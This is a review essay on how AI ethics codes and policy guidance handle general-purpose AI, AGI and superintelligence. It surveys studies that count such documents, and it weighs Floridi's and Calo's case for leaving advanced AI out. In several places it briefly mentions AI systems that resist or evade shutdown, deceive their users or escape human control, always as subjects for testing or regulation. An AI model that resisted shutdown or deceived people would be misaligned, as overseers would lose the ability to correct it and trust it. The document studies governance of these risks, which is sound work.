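# How AI ethics codes and policy guidance treat general-purpose and advanced AI

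## What the documents are, and what general-purpose and advanced AI mean

An AI ethics code, or set of ethics guidelines, states principles or duties for people who build, buy or use artificial intelligence (AI), and has no legal force. Policy guidance advises governments, regulators or organisations on how to govern AI. Since about 2016, governments, companies, professional bodies and campaign groups have issued hundreds of these documents. Most were written with single-use systems in mind, such as software that ranks job applicants or reads X-rays. Many say little or nothing about models that can do almost any task, and machines that might one day match or outdo people at all intellectual work get even less attention.

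### Who writes them, and for whom

International bodies wrote several of the best-known texts. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI Principles in 2019. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, followed with a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021. In October 2023 the G7 governments published a code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced systems. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which sorts such instruments by legal force, also lists two regional ones from 2024, the African Union's Continental AI Strategy and a guide from ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG) wrote the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI (2019).

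Companies mostly write policies for themselves. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that twelve companies published or updated a Frontier AI Safety Framework in 2025. A framework of this kind describes how a developer plans to manage risks as its models grow more capable. The Safety Report itself, which governments commissioned at a summit in 2023, is an assessment of the science by more than 100 experts and recommends no policies. Campaigners usually address governments. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, for example, asks them to ban the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI.

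Whom a document addresses affects what it can achieve. For example, a hospital can follow advice on checking diagnostic software before buying it, but cannot change how the model's developer trained it.

All of these texts are soft law, meaning they set expectations that no court can enforce. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, open for signature since September 2024, is a treaty and therefore not soft law. An early overview, *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019), found almost nothing binding among the documents it covered and raised the worry of "ethics washing", in which codes exist for show while unethical uses continue. In 2021, Gutierrez and Marchant predicted that soft law would remain the dominant form of AI governance for the foreseeable future (quoted in *Regulatory Markets*, 2023).

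That forecast has held up fairly well despite the volume of new legislation. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) coded the provisions relevant to general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions that host no leading developer, including the EU, the United Kingdom, India and Brazil. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. The count excludes the United States and China. It also excludes voluntary company commitments, which would have lowered the share.

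### How soft law gains influence

A Council of Europe primer, *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021), describes soft law, which has no legal force, as flexible and quick to put in place. It notes that organisations can build guidelines, codes and certification labels into their purchasing and auditing, but it also says that self-regulation should not replace the duties of states.

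Ethics codes can spread through procurement. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) gives the example of defence purchasing in the United States, where suppliers, including foreign ones, must meet the buyer's standards to win contracts. A purchasing rule in one country therefore shapes products made in others. Similarly, if a ministry copies a code's testing clause into its tenders, suppliers must meet that clause to sell to the ministry. The paper also describes an urgent demand for AI-specific public procurement standards outside defence, which suggests that codes have not yet spread far through procurement.

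The documents also include technical standards. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, is not legally binding by itself. A legislature can make a standard binding by naming it in a statute, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) presents this technique as a way to align different countries' rules.

Wording from soft law can also become part of later legislation. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) notes that the EU's AI Act took its definition of an "AI system" from the OECD's principles. Those principles are not binding, but the definition now helps determine which products the Act covers.

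Precise text spreads most easily by all these routes, because a purchasing officer or a legislative drafter can copy a definition or a test but cannot use a line as vague as "AI should serve humanity".

### General-purpose AI

General-purpose AI means AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess or ranking search results. A model is the trained mathematical core, and a system is the usable product built around it. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the interim edition of the Safety Report, gives the example of ChatGPT, a system, and GPT-4, the model it then used.

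Whether a model is general-purpose depends only on the breadth of its tasks. A model that handles only text can qualify, and so can one that works only within structural biology, if its tasks there are varied enough. The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) still counts a model as general-purpose after a developer has adapted it mainly to a smaller set of tasks. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same result by looking at the training method. It identifies general-purpose AI by self-supervision, in which a model learns by filling in gaps in its own training data rather than by training for a particular job. A model trained this way remains general-purpose even if it is later tuned for a particular job.

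The term "general-purpose AI" is recent and loosely defined. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (2023) reports that few people used it before the EU began to draft the AI Act. The paper also cites a finding that 45% of those asked regarded their own systems as general-purpose, at a time when the draft definition gave no clear criteria for deciding. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) identifies a deeper difficulty, which is that the number of uses a system has depends on how one describes them. A chatbot has only one use if that use is described as "predicting the next fragment of text", and an ordinary encryption routine looks more general than any chatbot if every product that contains it counts as a use.

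### AGI, superintelligence and advanced AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that equals or surpasses humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is a system that greatly surpasses humans on nearly all of them. The interim Safety Report warned readers not to confuse AGI with general-purpose AI, which Bengio called "a much weaker concept". According to the 2025 edition, several existing AI systems met its criteria for general-purpose AI, while AGI typically refers to a potential future system. The 2026 glossary calls AGI "hypothetical" and has no entry for superintelligence.

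In "general-purpose AI", "general" refers only to the range of tasks a system can do, while in "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) it also refers to how well the system does them compared with people. A model that translates, summarises and writes code, all at the standard of a mediocre student, is general-purpose AI but far from AGI.

Definitions of AGI also vary, which is one reason people dispute whether any system qualifies. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* recounts a leaked document in which OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI by the money a system brings in. The paper objects that BlackRock's trading software would probably count as more general than a language model by that measure.

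Readers confuse general-purpose AI and AGI partly because the names are so alike. For example, in a section on AGI, which it describes as speculative, *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) treats the general-purpose provisions of the draft AI Act as rules about AGI. But the draft definition it quotes depends on whether people can adapt a system to many applications for which nobody specifically designed it, and does not require human-level performance. The article also takes GPT-4's range of tasks as a sign of progress towards AGI. This confusion is more understandable, because many people expect AGI, if it comes, to grow out of general-purpose systems. Writers on safety often cover both together. The stated scope of the 2025 Safety Report, for example, is the most advanced general-purpose systems of its time and future ones that might be more capable.

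Drafters also blur the boundary between general-purpose and task-specific AI. Wang and colleagues cite a New York bill that defines AI as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, although its provisions on the theft of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) clearly concern generative systems. Conversely, a New Mexico bill's definition covers systems that generate content, but the bill requires developers to disclose the "factors in the data" behind an output, which makes sense for a credit-scoring model but very little for a chatbot.

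Someone who takes "general-purpose" to mean AGI will think a document covers future systems when it covers only present ones, or will dismiss duties on existing products as speculation about future ones.

"Advanced AI" is the broad term for the most capable general-purpose systems of the day and possible successors such as AGI and superintelligence. "Frontier AI" is narrower and usually means particularly capable general-purpose AI. The systems these terms cover change as AI improves. In May 2024 Bengio gave GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as the most advanced examples, and none of them would be on such a list now. A timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of capability.

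"Systemic risk" has two meanings in this field. In the EU AI Act, it means a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, and this is the sense to assume unless a source uses the term differently. Bengio and colleagues instead use it for the effects of widespread deployment on society, such as disruption of the labour market.

### Duties that attach to a use, and duties that attach to a model

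Use-based guidance attaches duties to an application, such as hiring or medical diagnosis. Model-based guidance attaches them to a model because of its capabilities or scale, regardless of its use.

A firm might sell a tool that recruiters use only to screen CVs, trained on past applications whose outcomes the firm knows. A use-based rule works well here, such as one requiring anyone who ranks applicants with AI to check whether it rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men. A tester can check this by holding back some of the past applications from training, running the tool on them and comparing the results for women and men.

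A recruiter might instead paste forty CVs into a chatbot and ask for the best five. The rule still applies to the recruiter because it covers hiring, but it places no duty on the chatbot's developer, who may never learn that any hiring took place. A model-based rule would place a duty on the developer by requiring anyone who trains a model with more than a stated amount of computing power to test it for dangerous capabilities before release. That rule applies however customers use the model. It would probably not cover the small CV tool, and it does nothing for applicants the chatbot leaves out of the top five.

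According to Schwab and colleagues, the G20's 2019 principles and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation distinguish between AI systems by application, if at all, and the G7's 2023 Hiroshima Process was the first multilateral instrument to define its scope by capability. National rules still focus more on use than on capability. In the twenty jurisdictions, prohibitions target what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do.

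Each approach has a rationale. Schwab and colleagues point out that training fixes a model's capabilities and that every product built on the model inherits them, though they may not be visible in any single application. Wang and colleagues counter, in effect, that a rule for the model can rely on little except technical measures such as size and computing power, which are often poor proxies for the harms that particular applications cause.

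### Four levels of treatment

A document can treat advanced AI at one of four levels. The examples in the table are invented and written as if they came from a national health ministry's guidance.

| Level | What the document contains | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing on advanced AI | "Hospitals must test diagnostic software for bias before they use it." |
| Mention | A reference, with no view on what anyone should do | "Some researchers expect AI to match human abilities within decades." |
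| Aspiration | A goal, with no named party or no checkable act | "Highly capable AI should always remain under human control." |
| Operative provision | An instruction to a named party to do something checkable | "Developers of frontier models must send us their loss-of-control test results 30 days before release." |

The distinction between aspirations and operative provisions matters most in practice and is the most open to argument. Schwab and colleagues apply a similar test to provisions on evaluation, counting them only if they direct an identified actor to measure or check something specific. A duty to audit every year does not count if it leaves open what the audit examines. They also separate provisions that act on a risk specific to general-purpose AI from those that only cite such AI as background. This is close to the distinction between an operative provision and a mention.

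The scale measures how specific a passage is, not its legal force, so a voluntary code can contain operative provisions and a statute can contain aspirations. A text that never uses the term AGI may still tell developers to test whether a system resists being shut down. Schwab and colleagues check for provisions on loss of control before they ask whether an instrument concerns general-purpose AI, because the reverse order tends to screen such provisions out. A single document can also be at different levels of the scale for different topics, as when it gives firm instructions about today's general-purpose models but does not mention superintelligence.

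People disagree about which level a document should reach. One view is that guidance should leave out advanced AI and deal with systems and harms that already exist. Another is that it should name advanced AI and set duties for it in advance. A third is that guidance should work whenever AGI arrives, or if it never does. People who hold these views disagree on four questions: why most documents leave out advanced AI, what their writers assumed about timelines, whether anyone can write useful guidance for systems without a fixed use, and whether covering advanced AI changes which risks get attention.

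## How often ethics documents address advanced AI

Between 2018 and 2022, several research teams collected AI ethics documents and counted how often they covered particular topics. Most documents from those years probably said nothing about AGI or superintelligence, but no survey shows exactly how many mentioned either. In one survey, about 2% of documents deal mainly with long-term problems, a figure that excludes documents that address such problems without focusing on them. At least one of the 21 major guidelines in another survey discusses malevolent AGI or existential threats, although the survey reports that none do.

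The earliest survey, *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018), is a keyword search of 27 sets of principles. *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) sorts the contents of 84 documents by ethical principle, and *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld and colleagues, 2020) does much the same for 36. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) compares 21 guidelines issue by issue. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2022) has the largest sample, with 200 documents.

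| Survey | Documents | Method | Result on advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 27 | Keyword search on ten topics, one of them AGI and superintelligence | Most documents do not cover the topic |
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | Two researchers grouped passages by ethical principle | No category for it |
| Hagendorff | 21 | The author marked each issue a guideline discusses in at least a paragraph | Dangers of AGI "not discussed in any" |
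| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | Principles grouped under eight themes | No theme for it |
| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | One team member gave each document one of three time horizons | 47% short-term, 52% both, about 2% long-term |

These numbers are out of date. Of the 200 documents that Corrêa and colleagues reviewed, 129 date from 2017 to 2019, and another 27 have no date. Jobin's team stopped collecting documents in April 2019. Even the Corrêa paper, dated June 2022, came out five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Hardly anyone had used a general-purpose model in 2018, so it is unsurprising that a code written that year would leave them out.

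The surveys are also not independent of one another. They cover many of the same documents, which partly explains any agreement between them. Corrêa's team drew on an inventory kept by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation, and on an online collection set up by Zeng's team. Zeng's, Jobin's and Hagendorff's samples all include the Asilomar AI Principles, which the Future of Life Institute published in 2017, and the OpenAI Charter of 2018. The samples also lean heavily towards the United States and the United Kingdom, which together account for 34 of Jobin's 84 documents and 82 of Corrêa's 200.

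### Why counts of principles miss advanced AI

Jobin and colleagues used the most careful procedure. One researcher tagged every relevant passage, producing 3,457 tags, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers then grouped the tags into broader categories and checked the groupings for consistency, arriving at eleven principles. Transparency appears in 73 of the 84 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, privacy in 47, and solidarity, the least common, in six.

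AGI is not on the list because the categories are values and AGI is a kind of technology. If a document said that developers must make sure superintelligence benefits all of humanity, this method would count the sentence under beneficence, along with promises that AI will improve customer service.

The OpenAI Charter is about AGI from its opening lines. Jobin and colleagues cite it on industry standards, benefits to humanity, and avoiding concentrated power and conflicts of interest. They cite the Asilomar principles on privacy and economic prosperity, among other things. Nothing in those passages indicates that either document deals with AGI or superintelligence.

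The eight themes that Fjeld and colleagues used have the same limitation. Corrêa and colleagues report that fairness appears in all 36 documents in the Fjeld review, privacy and accountability in 97%, and human control of technology in 69%. Human control is the theme closest to worries about advanced AI, but it would presumably cover a rule that lets doctors overrule diagnostic software as well as a rule about keeping control of a superintelligence.

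Ryan and Stahl (2020), in *Artificial intelligence ethics guidelines for developers and users*, took 82 of the documents in Jobin's survey, added nine, and sorted the instructions in them under the same eleven principles. They wanted to explain the instructions to developers and users, so they kept more of the detail. One instruction, from a 2016 document by the US National Science and Technology Council, is that AI organisations should tell governments how they are progressing and how likely they are to reach particular milestones, so that governments can plan. This is close to an operative provision, and it concerns growing capabilities rather than any one use. Ryan and Stahl file it under "communication", a branch of transparency, so a tally by principle would count it as one more document in favour of transparency.

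### Searching for the words themselves

Of the five teams, only Zeng and colleagues made AGI a category in advance. They chose keywords by hand for ten topics. For AGI and superintelligence, these were "AGI", "superintelligence" and "super intelligence". They then expanded each list using word vectors, which represent words as strings of numbers so that a computer can find words with similar meanings. They counted a document as covering a topic if it contained any word on that topic's list even once.

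That test is very easy to pass, since a document that mentioned superintelligence only to dismiss it would count. Even so, Zeng's team concluded that most of the principles they examined do not cover AGI or superintelligence. At least one document does, because it covered all ten topics. The paper shows the results for individual documents only in charts and gives no total for this topic, so a more exact figure than "most" is not available.

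The search could also miss a document that warned of human extinction but used none of the keywords. The team also usually extracted only the titles of principles and any comments needed to understand them. They took only the general principles from the second draft of *Ethically Aligned Design*, a very long document by the engineers' association IEEE, so the search did not cover the draft's separate chapter on the safety of AGI and superintelligence.

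A code that never mentions advanced AI may also still cover it. Hagendorff notes that the guidelines he examined almost always refer simply to "AI", and Corrêa and colleagues found that only 111 of their 200 documents try to define their subject. If a code requires "AI systems" to be safe without defining the term, its authors may not have had a chatbot in mind, let alone AGI, but the text exempts neither. Zeng's team also caution that low coverage of a topic may reflect a choice of emphasis rather than a failure to consider it.

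### What the 2% figure measures

Corrêa and colleagues sorted documents by what they called "impact scope", meaning the dangers that motivate a document's recommendations. Each document went into exactly one of three classes:

- Short-term documents focus mainly on problems with current technology, such as algorithmic discrimination, opacity and privacy.
- Long-term documents focus mainly on problems that future systems may cause. The examples are sentient AI, misaligned AGI (AGI whose goals conflict with human ones), superintelligent AI and existential risk.
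- Documents in the combined class deal with short-term problems and also point out long-term effects. The examples here include existential risk again, along with autonomous weapons, environmental sustainability, job losses and the need to update education.

The results section classes 47% of the documents as short-term, 52% as combined and 2% as long-term. The discussion section gives the long-term share as 1.5%, or three of the 200 documents. The combined class must then hold 103 or 104 documents, depending on rounding.

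So the 2% is the share of documents that are mainly about long-term problems, not the share that mention them. A code with nine chapters on bias and privacy and a tenth on superintelligence would be in the combined class, as would a code whose only long-term concern was retraining workers.

On these figures, the share of documents that mention AGI, superintelligence or existential risk could be as low as 1.5% if everything in the combined class is about jobs, weapons and the environment. It could be about 54% if every document in that class touches on advanced AI. Neither extreme is plausible, but the published percentages do not narrow the range. The share could be slightly higher than 54%, because a document that focuses "mainly" on short-term problems may still mention AGI in passing.

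The paper's discussion blurs this distinction. It describes the attention given to long-term impacts as "seemingly low" and cites the 1.5%, but more than half of the documents pay some attention to these impacts under the paper's own classification.

Corrêa and colleagues classed three documents as focused mainly on the long term, two from academic institutions and one from a non-profit organisation. They report these shares as 66% and 33%, and write that these types of institution think more about the long term. Academic institutions produced 25 documents (12.5% of the sample), so about 8% of academic documents focus mainly on the long term. For non-profits, it is one document in about 32, or 3%. Three documents are too few to conclude that academics worry more than companies about advanced AI.

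The classification also depends on one person's judgement. Ten researchers divided up the documents for a first reading, but a single team member then reviewed all 200 and made the final classifications, consulting colleagues when in doubt. The team chose this method to make the labels more consistent, which it does, but it leaves no second set of labels to compare them with. The boundary between "short-term" and "combined" is particularly uncertain because almost any document that mentions jobs could fall on either side. If the reviewer applied "combined" too generously, the 52% is too high by an unknown amount. The long-term class is so small that moving a single document would change it by a third.

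The definition of "long-term" raises a separate problem. Corrêa and colleagues define long-term problems as those of technologies that are "not yet a reality", and infer that the risks are hypothetical or at best uncertain. This links when a problem might arise, whether the technology exists, and how likely the harm is, though each can vary independently. For example, a passage written in 2018 about machines that hold open-ended conversations and write working software would have concerned future systems at the time, but the same passage describes ordinary products today.

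### Did none of the 21 guidelines discuss AGI?

Hagendorff makes the strongest claim in this literature. He writes that none of the guidelines he compared discusses the danger of a malevolent AGI or existential threats, and he calls this the "most striking aspect" of his comparison. In his conclusion he goes further and lists malevolent AGI among the subjects the guidelines do not mention.

He also says that he counted a guideline as covering an issue only if it discussed the issue explicitly in at least one paragraph. Isolated mentions without explanation did not count, except in guidelines so short that they consist entirely of brief mentions.

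At least four of the guidelines in Hagendorff's sample deal with AGI or superintelligence, and all four pass this test. The word counts in the table are his.

| Guideline | Words | What it contains | Covered under his rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles (2017) | 646 | Principles on existential risk, self-improving AI and superintelligence | Yes, as a short document |
| OpenAI Charter (2018) | 441 | Commitments on the safe development of AGI, its main subject | Yes, even without the exception |
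| Beijing AI Principles (2019) | 766 | A principle encouraging research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence | Yes, as a short document |
| IEEE, *Ethically Aligned Design*, first draft (2016) | 40,915 | A chapter on the safety of AGI and superintelligence | Yes, under the ordinary rule |

The Beijing principles are the most debatable case because they give advanced AI only a couple of sentences. But the document is only 766 words long, and if a couple of sentences were too few to count, most of its other issues would not count either. Hagendorff lists many of those issues as covered.

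These four may not be the only exceptions. The Obama administration's 2016 report on AI, also in the sample, discusses superintelligent machines, though only to advise that they should have little influence on current policy. The version of the HLEG guidelines that Hagendorff used, the December 2018 consultation draft, still had a passage on longer-term concerns such as AGI.

The Asilomar principles explicitly call for planning against existential risks, which refutes the part of his statement about existential threats, since he made the claim about all 21 guidelines. The part about AGI might be defensible because it specifies "malevolent" AGI, and the four guidelines in the table mostly cover accidents, misuse and careless competition, not machines that wish people harm.

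Hagendorff cites a paper by Zeng and colleagues that had already pointed to the Asilomar principles' caution about self-improvement in advanced AI systems. His error may come from his table, which has no row for AGI. The table describes the OpenAI Charter as a set of short principles for the ethical use of AI and marks it as covering issues such as safety and the common good. As in the counts by principle, a document about AGI is recorded as one about safety.

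A weaker claim, that most of the 21 guidelines do not discuss AGI or existential threats, is probably true. Several are very short lists by companies, and Microsoft's is only 75 words long. But the table has no row for AGI, so readers would have to check the guidelines themselves to confirm this.

Corrêa and colleagues repeat Hagendorff's finding in this weaker form. They list a "lack of discussion" of long-term risks, such as AGI safety and existential risks, among the blind spots he identified. That wording allows for the exceptions, but they do not mention that his own statement allowed none. Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024), in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, a review of literature up to January 2023, likewise say that few statements of AI principles pay attention to future systems. Unlike "none", "few" is consistent with both the keyword search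 and the four exceptions.

### Surveys of newer documents

More recent projects have better categories but count other kinds of documents. *The AI risk repository* (2024) combines many earlier classifications of AI risk into one, which includes loss of control alongside privacy, weapons development and economic harm. It reviews these classifications rather than ethics codes, so it does not show how many codes address each risk.

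A project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has since applied a risk classification of this kind to governance documents. According to *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), the project scored more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents from one to three on how fully they cover each of 24 types of risk. To be scored as covering a risk well, a document must refer to it clearly and specifically and describe it in at least several sentences, which is close to Hagendorff's rule of one paragraph. Because the list of risks was fixed beforehand, a document that omits a risk gets a low score for it, whereas a count of principles would not record the omission. But the archive behind the project concentrates on law and official policy, including most federal laws and regulations enacted or proposed in the United States since 2020.

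Schwab and colleagues' survey of twenty jurisdictions also covers loss of control, but it counts individual provisions, so its results do not show what share of documents address the subject.

None of these three projects counts ethics codes, so none updates the figures from 2022. Anyone doing a new count would also have to decide which documents to include. The safety frameworks that twelve AI companies published or updated in 2025 were written to address advanced AI, and documents of that type did not exist when Corrêa's team did its work. Including them would raise the share of documents that address advanced AI, even if hospitals, ministries and professional bodies were still writing the same codes as in 2018.

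## The case for leaving advanced AI out of guidance

The surveys count how often documents leave out advanced AI, but they cannot show whether the omission was deliberate. Some omissions are probably oversights, but leaving out advanced AI can also be a considered choice, and there are five main arguments for it. First, a code applies to practitioners, who can act only on systems they handle. Second, nobody can write a checkable duty for a system they cannot describe. Third, the evidence on AGI risk is thin. Fourth, speculation makes a document less credible. Fifth, general principles will cover later systems anyway.

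Two of the best-known sceptics are the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the law professor Ryan Calo. They wrote about what deserves attention in AI ethics and policy without setting out rules for drafting codes, so some of the five arguments go further than they did.

### What Floridi and Calo argued

Floridi begins *Should we be afraid of AI?* (2016) by comparing fear of ultraintelligent machines to panicking about monsters in a dark room instead of turning on the light and avoiding the furniture. The furniture stands for the ordinary damage done by badly designed technology, such as Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew from Twitter after 16 hours because it had begun repeating abuse it learned from users.

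Floridi uses "true AI" to mean machines like the thinking robots in films, and he later treats the term as another name for AGI. In the 2016 essay, he calls true AI logically possible but "utterly implausible", because nobody knows how to begin building it and people understand little about their own brains.

Floridi's *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (2015) answers two common arguments for caution. The first is that if a superintelligence appeared, humanity would be in deep trouble. Floridi agrees, but adds that the same is true of the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse, and that the warning gives nobody a reason to prepare unless there is some reason to expect a superintelligence. The second is only that superintelligence could appear. Floridi replies that "could" has a strong sense, as when someone who already feels unwell could be sick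 tomorrow, and a weak sense, as when a long-lost relative could have just left you ten million dollars. He thinks only the strong kind of possibility is worth planning for.

In *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, Floridi (2022) asks for evidence that something in current or foreseeable computer science makes ultraintelligence even remotely plausible. An opinion piece about him in The Next Web (2016) objected that something may still happen even if it has not happened yet, but he had already granted that.

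Floridi expects machines to take over more and more tasks, including some beyond human ability. He calls this agency without intelligence. A conversation with him published in Public Seminar (2025) still covered the difference between solving a puzzle and understanding it.

This distinction weakens Floridi's case as an argument about guidance. Whether a system counts as AGI, in the sense used here, depends on what it can do, not on whether it understands anything. A machine that breaks into a power company's network does the same damage whether or not it understands what it is doing. Floridi gives good reasons to keep robots from films out of a hospital's ethics code, but he also forecasts that machines will outperform people at ever more tasks, which is a reason for guidance to cover highly capable systems.

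In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Calo (2017) considers three ways AI might end humanity. First, it might kill everyone out of malice, which he says has almost no support in the computer science literature. Second, it might do so by accident while pursuing an arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips. Calo finds this unlikely because the machine would have to be too primitive to consider anything beyond that goal, yet clever enough to outwit all of humanity. Third, people might use AI to attack society. He takes this more seriously and mentions nuclear security and financial markets, but he sees few ways such attacks could lead to extinction.

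Calo concludes that AI poses no existential threat in the foreseeable future, and he worries that attention to the subject distracts policymakers from present harms. But he concedes that even a remote chance of catastrophe deserves some attention.

Calo doubts that anyone has a path to machines that rival people in every domain. In a footnote, however, he gives a much weaker meaning of AGI, as systems that can do tasks in more than one domain without necessarily mastering them all. Chatbots now do that. Drafters who followed Calo in 2017 had a reason to leave human extinction out of their guidance, but little reason to leave out general-purpose systems.

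### Codes for people who do particular work

The argument about practitioners is most convincing for professional codes. The Association for Computing Machinery, a society for people who work in computing, adopted its current Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct in June 2018. The code applies to all computing professionals, from students to managers, and is a basis for remedial action when someone violates it (ACM, 2018). It would be unfair to discipline a member over a duty concerning a machine that no member has worked on. IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, whose first draft has a chapter on AGI, was instead meant to advance public discussion. It could include speculation because nobody can be in breach of a discussion paper.

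The ACM's drafters certainly knew about AI. They reported in Communications of the ACM that many recent questions to the society's ethics committee concerned AI, machine learning and robotics. Comments on the first draft also raised the problem of autonomous machines that make ethically significant decisions, according to a later article in Communications of the ACM. Yet none of the principles in the final code mentions AI, AGI or general-purpose systems. These passages come closest:

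- Principle 2.5 calls for "extraordinary care" over risks in machine learning systems. If professionals cannot reliably predict a system's future risks, they must reassess them frequently as the system evolves in use, or not deploy it.
- Under principle 1.2, professionals should analyse the "emergent properties" of systems, meaning behaviour that appears only when the parts work together. They must also report signs of risk, and may need to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing.
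- Principle 2.9 advises that where misuse or harm is predictable or unavoidable, the best option may be not to build the system.
- Principle 3.7 is about systems that become part of society's infrastructure. Professionals should monitor how far society has come to depend on them, and where no suitable standard of care exists, they have a duty to make sure that someone develops one.

None of these duties depends on what a system is for, so all of them could apply to someone who trains a frontier model. The code rates as silent on AGI on the four-level scale, but principle 2.5 is close to an operative provision for any system with unpredictable risks.

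The argument about practitioners applies better to a web developer than to an engineer at a company that trains frontier models, who is just as much a computing professional but does work with the most capable systems in existence. Much guidance also addresses governments, which can fund research or set reporting rules for systems they will never operate. The argument therefore supports leaving AGI out of a hospital's code, but it is weak when applied to advice for AI developers or governments.

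Defenders of leaving advanced AI out of guidance can reply that professions will update their codes once their members encounter new systems. In April 2026, for example, the Institution of Civil Engineers announced a new code that reflects, among other things, the rise of AI (ICE, 2026). Revision is not always this timely. The ACM wrote its previous code in 1992, when the World Wide Web was in its infancy, and did not replace it until 2018. Another 26-year gap would put the next code in 2044.

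### Duties that nobody can check

A bank can test its loan software for bias because it knows what the software does and can look at past results, but an auditor would have nothing to test under a rule like "Developers must ensure that AGI is safe."

McLean, Read and colleagues (2021) give the technical reason in *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*. Most formal risk assessment methods start with a description of the tasks someone will perform and their goals, and the most advanced methods also need a description of the wider system around those tasks. Only three of the 16 articles that McLean and colleagues reviewed described what the AGI would do. The articles also used different names for it, including "strong AI", "artificial superintelligence", "superintelligent agent" and "powerful general artificial intelligence".

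In one of the 16 articles, Bradley (2020) applied the international risk management standard ISO 31000 to highly capable AI. The standard involves identifying risks and then assessing how likely and how serious they are, and Bradley found critical shortcomings in each step. If a careful organisation cannot get useful answers from an established method, a one-line duty in an ethics code is unlikely to do better.

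But a drafter does not need a full description of a system if the duty attaches to something the developer can observe. Nobody needs to know what AGI will look like to write or follow a rule such as "test whether each new model evades a shutdown command, and report the results". The 2016 US document that Ryan and Stahl filed under "communication" similarly asked AI organisations to tell governments about their progress towards milestones. Duties like these apply on the way to AGI, and they are only as good as the tests and milestones they rely on. The argument still has force for superintelligence, because useful tests are much harder to define.

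### How thin the evidence is

McLean and colleagues also provide the best numbers for the claim that there is little evidence on AGI risk. In August 2020 they searched three databases for peer-reviewed journal articles on the subject and found 97 unique records. Only 11 articles met their criteria, and the reference lists of those articles led them to five more. Eight of the 16 were philosophical discussions, five used some form of modelling, two assessed existing standards or legal arrangements, and one was a survey of public opinion. None focused on autonomous weapons or healthcare, where McLean and colleagues thought the risks could be especially serious.

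In 2018 or 2020, a ministry that bases its advice on peer-reviewed studies had a reasonable case for leaving advanced AI out of its guidance. It would have found very few studies to cite, and half of the articles argued from existing theories and concepts.

The count understates how much work existed. McLean and colleagues excluded books, preprints and conference papers, though they acknowledge that computer scientists routinely publish new research at conferences. They searched for phrases such as "artificial general intelligence" and "artificial superintelligence", so they could have missed an article that used only the word "superintelligence", or one that discussed AI systems pursuing unintended goals without mentioning AGI. They also assumed from the start that someone will create AGI, so their results are not evidence of how likely that is.

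They also thought the small number of peer-reviewed articles was no reason for silence. They worried it would lead policymakers to underestimate the risks, and they wanted work on risk management and regulation to begin immediately, whether or not AGI exists.

In 2020 there were hardly any general-purpose systems to study, but researchers can now test widely used models for behaviour such as deceiving their users. A new review under the 2021 rules would still exclude the International AI Safety Report, AI companies' safety frameworks and any study available only as a preprint. A low count of journal articles would therefore no longer be good evidence that little research exists.

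Findings about present models are evidence about AGI only to the extent that AGI will resemble them. Limited evidence is now a better reason to avoid detailed claims about superintelligence than to avoid guidance on the next few generations of general-purpose models.

### The cost to credibility

Suppose a health ministry publishes forty pages of sound advice on buying diagnostic software, followed by a page on superintelligence. A hospital manager who thinks the last page is science fiction may trust the other forty less.

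This worry had some basis when most of the early codes came out. In 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to scientists and public figures who had warned that AI could doom humanity. Floridi mentions the award and lists failed technology predictions, including Bill Gates's 2004 claim that spam would be solved within two years and a prediction by Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of Ethernet, that the internet would collapse in 1996. Calo reports the view that warnings of an AI apocalypse came almost entirely from people outside the field, though he had heard established computer scientists express similar fears.

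That last point is weaker now, because drafters can cite specialists on the risks of highly capable systems, such as Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers, who leads the International AI Safety Report.

Sceptical forecasts can also damage a writer's credibility. In 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, Floridi wrote that current and foreseeable smart technologies had the intelligence of an abacus. He can defend this claim because by intelligence he means more than performance. But anyone who relied on it to predict what the technology could soon do would have been badly unprepared.

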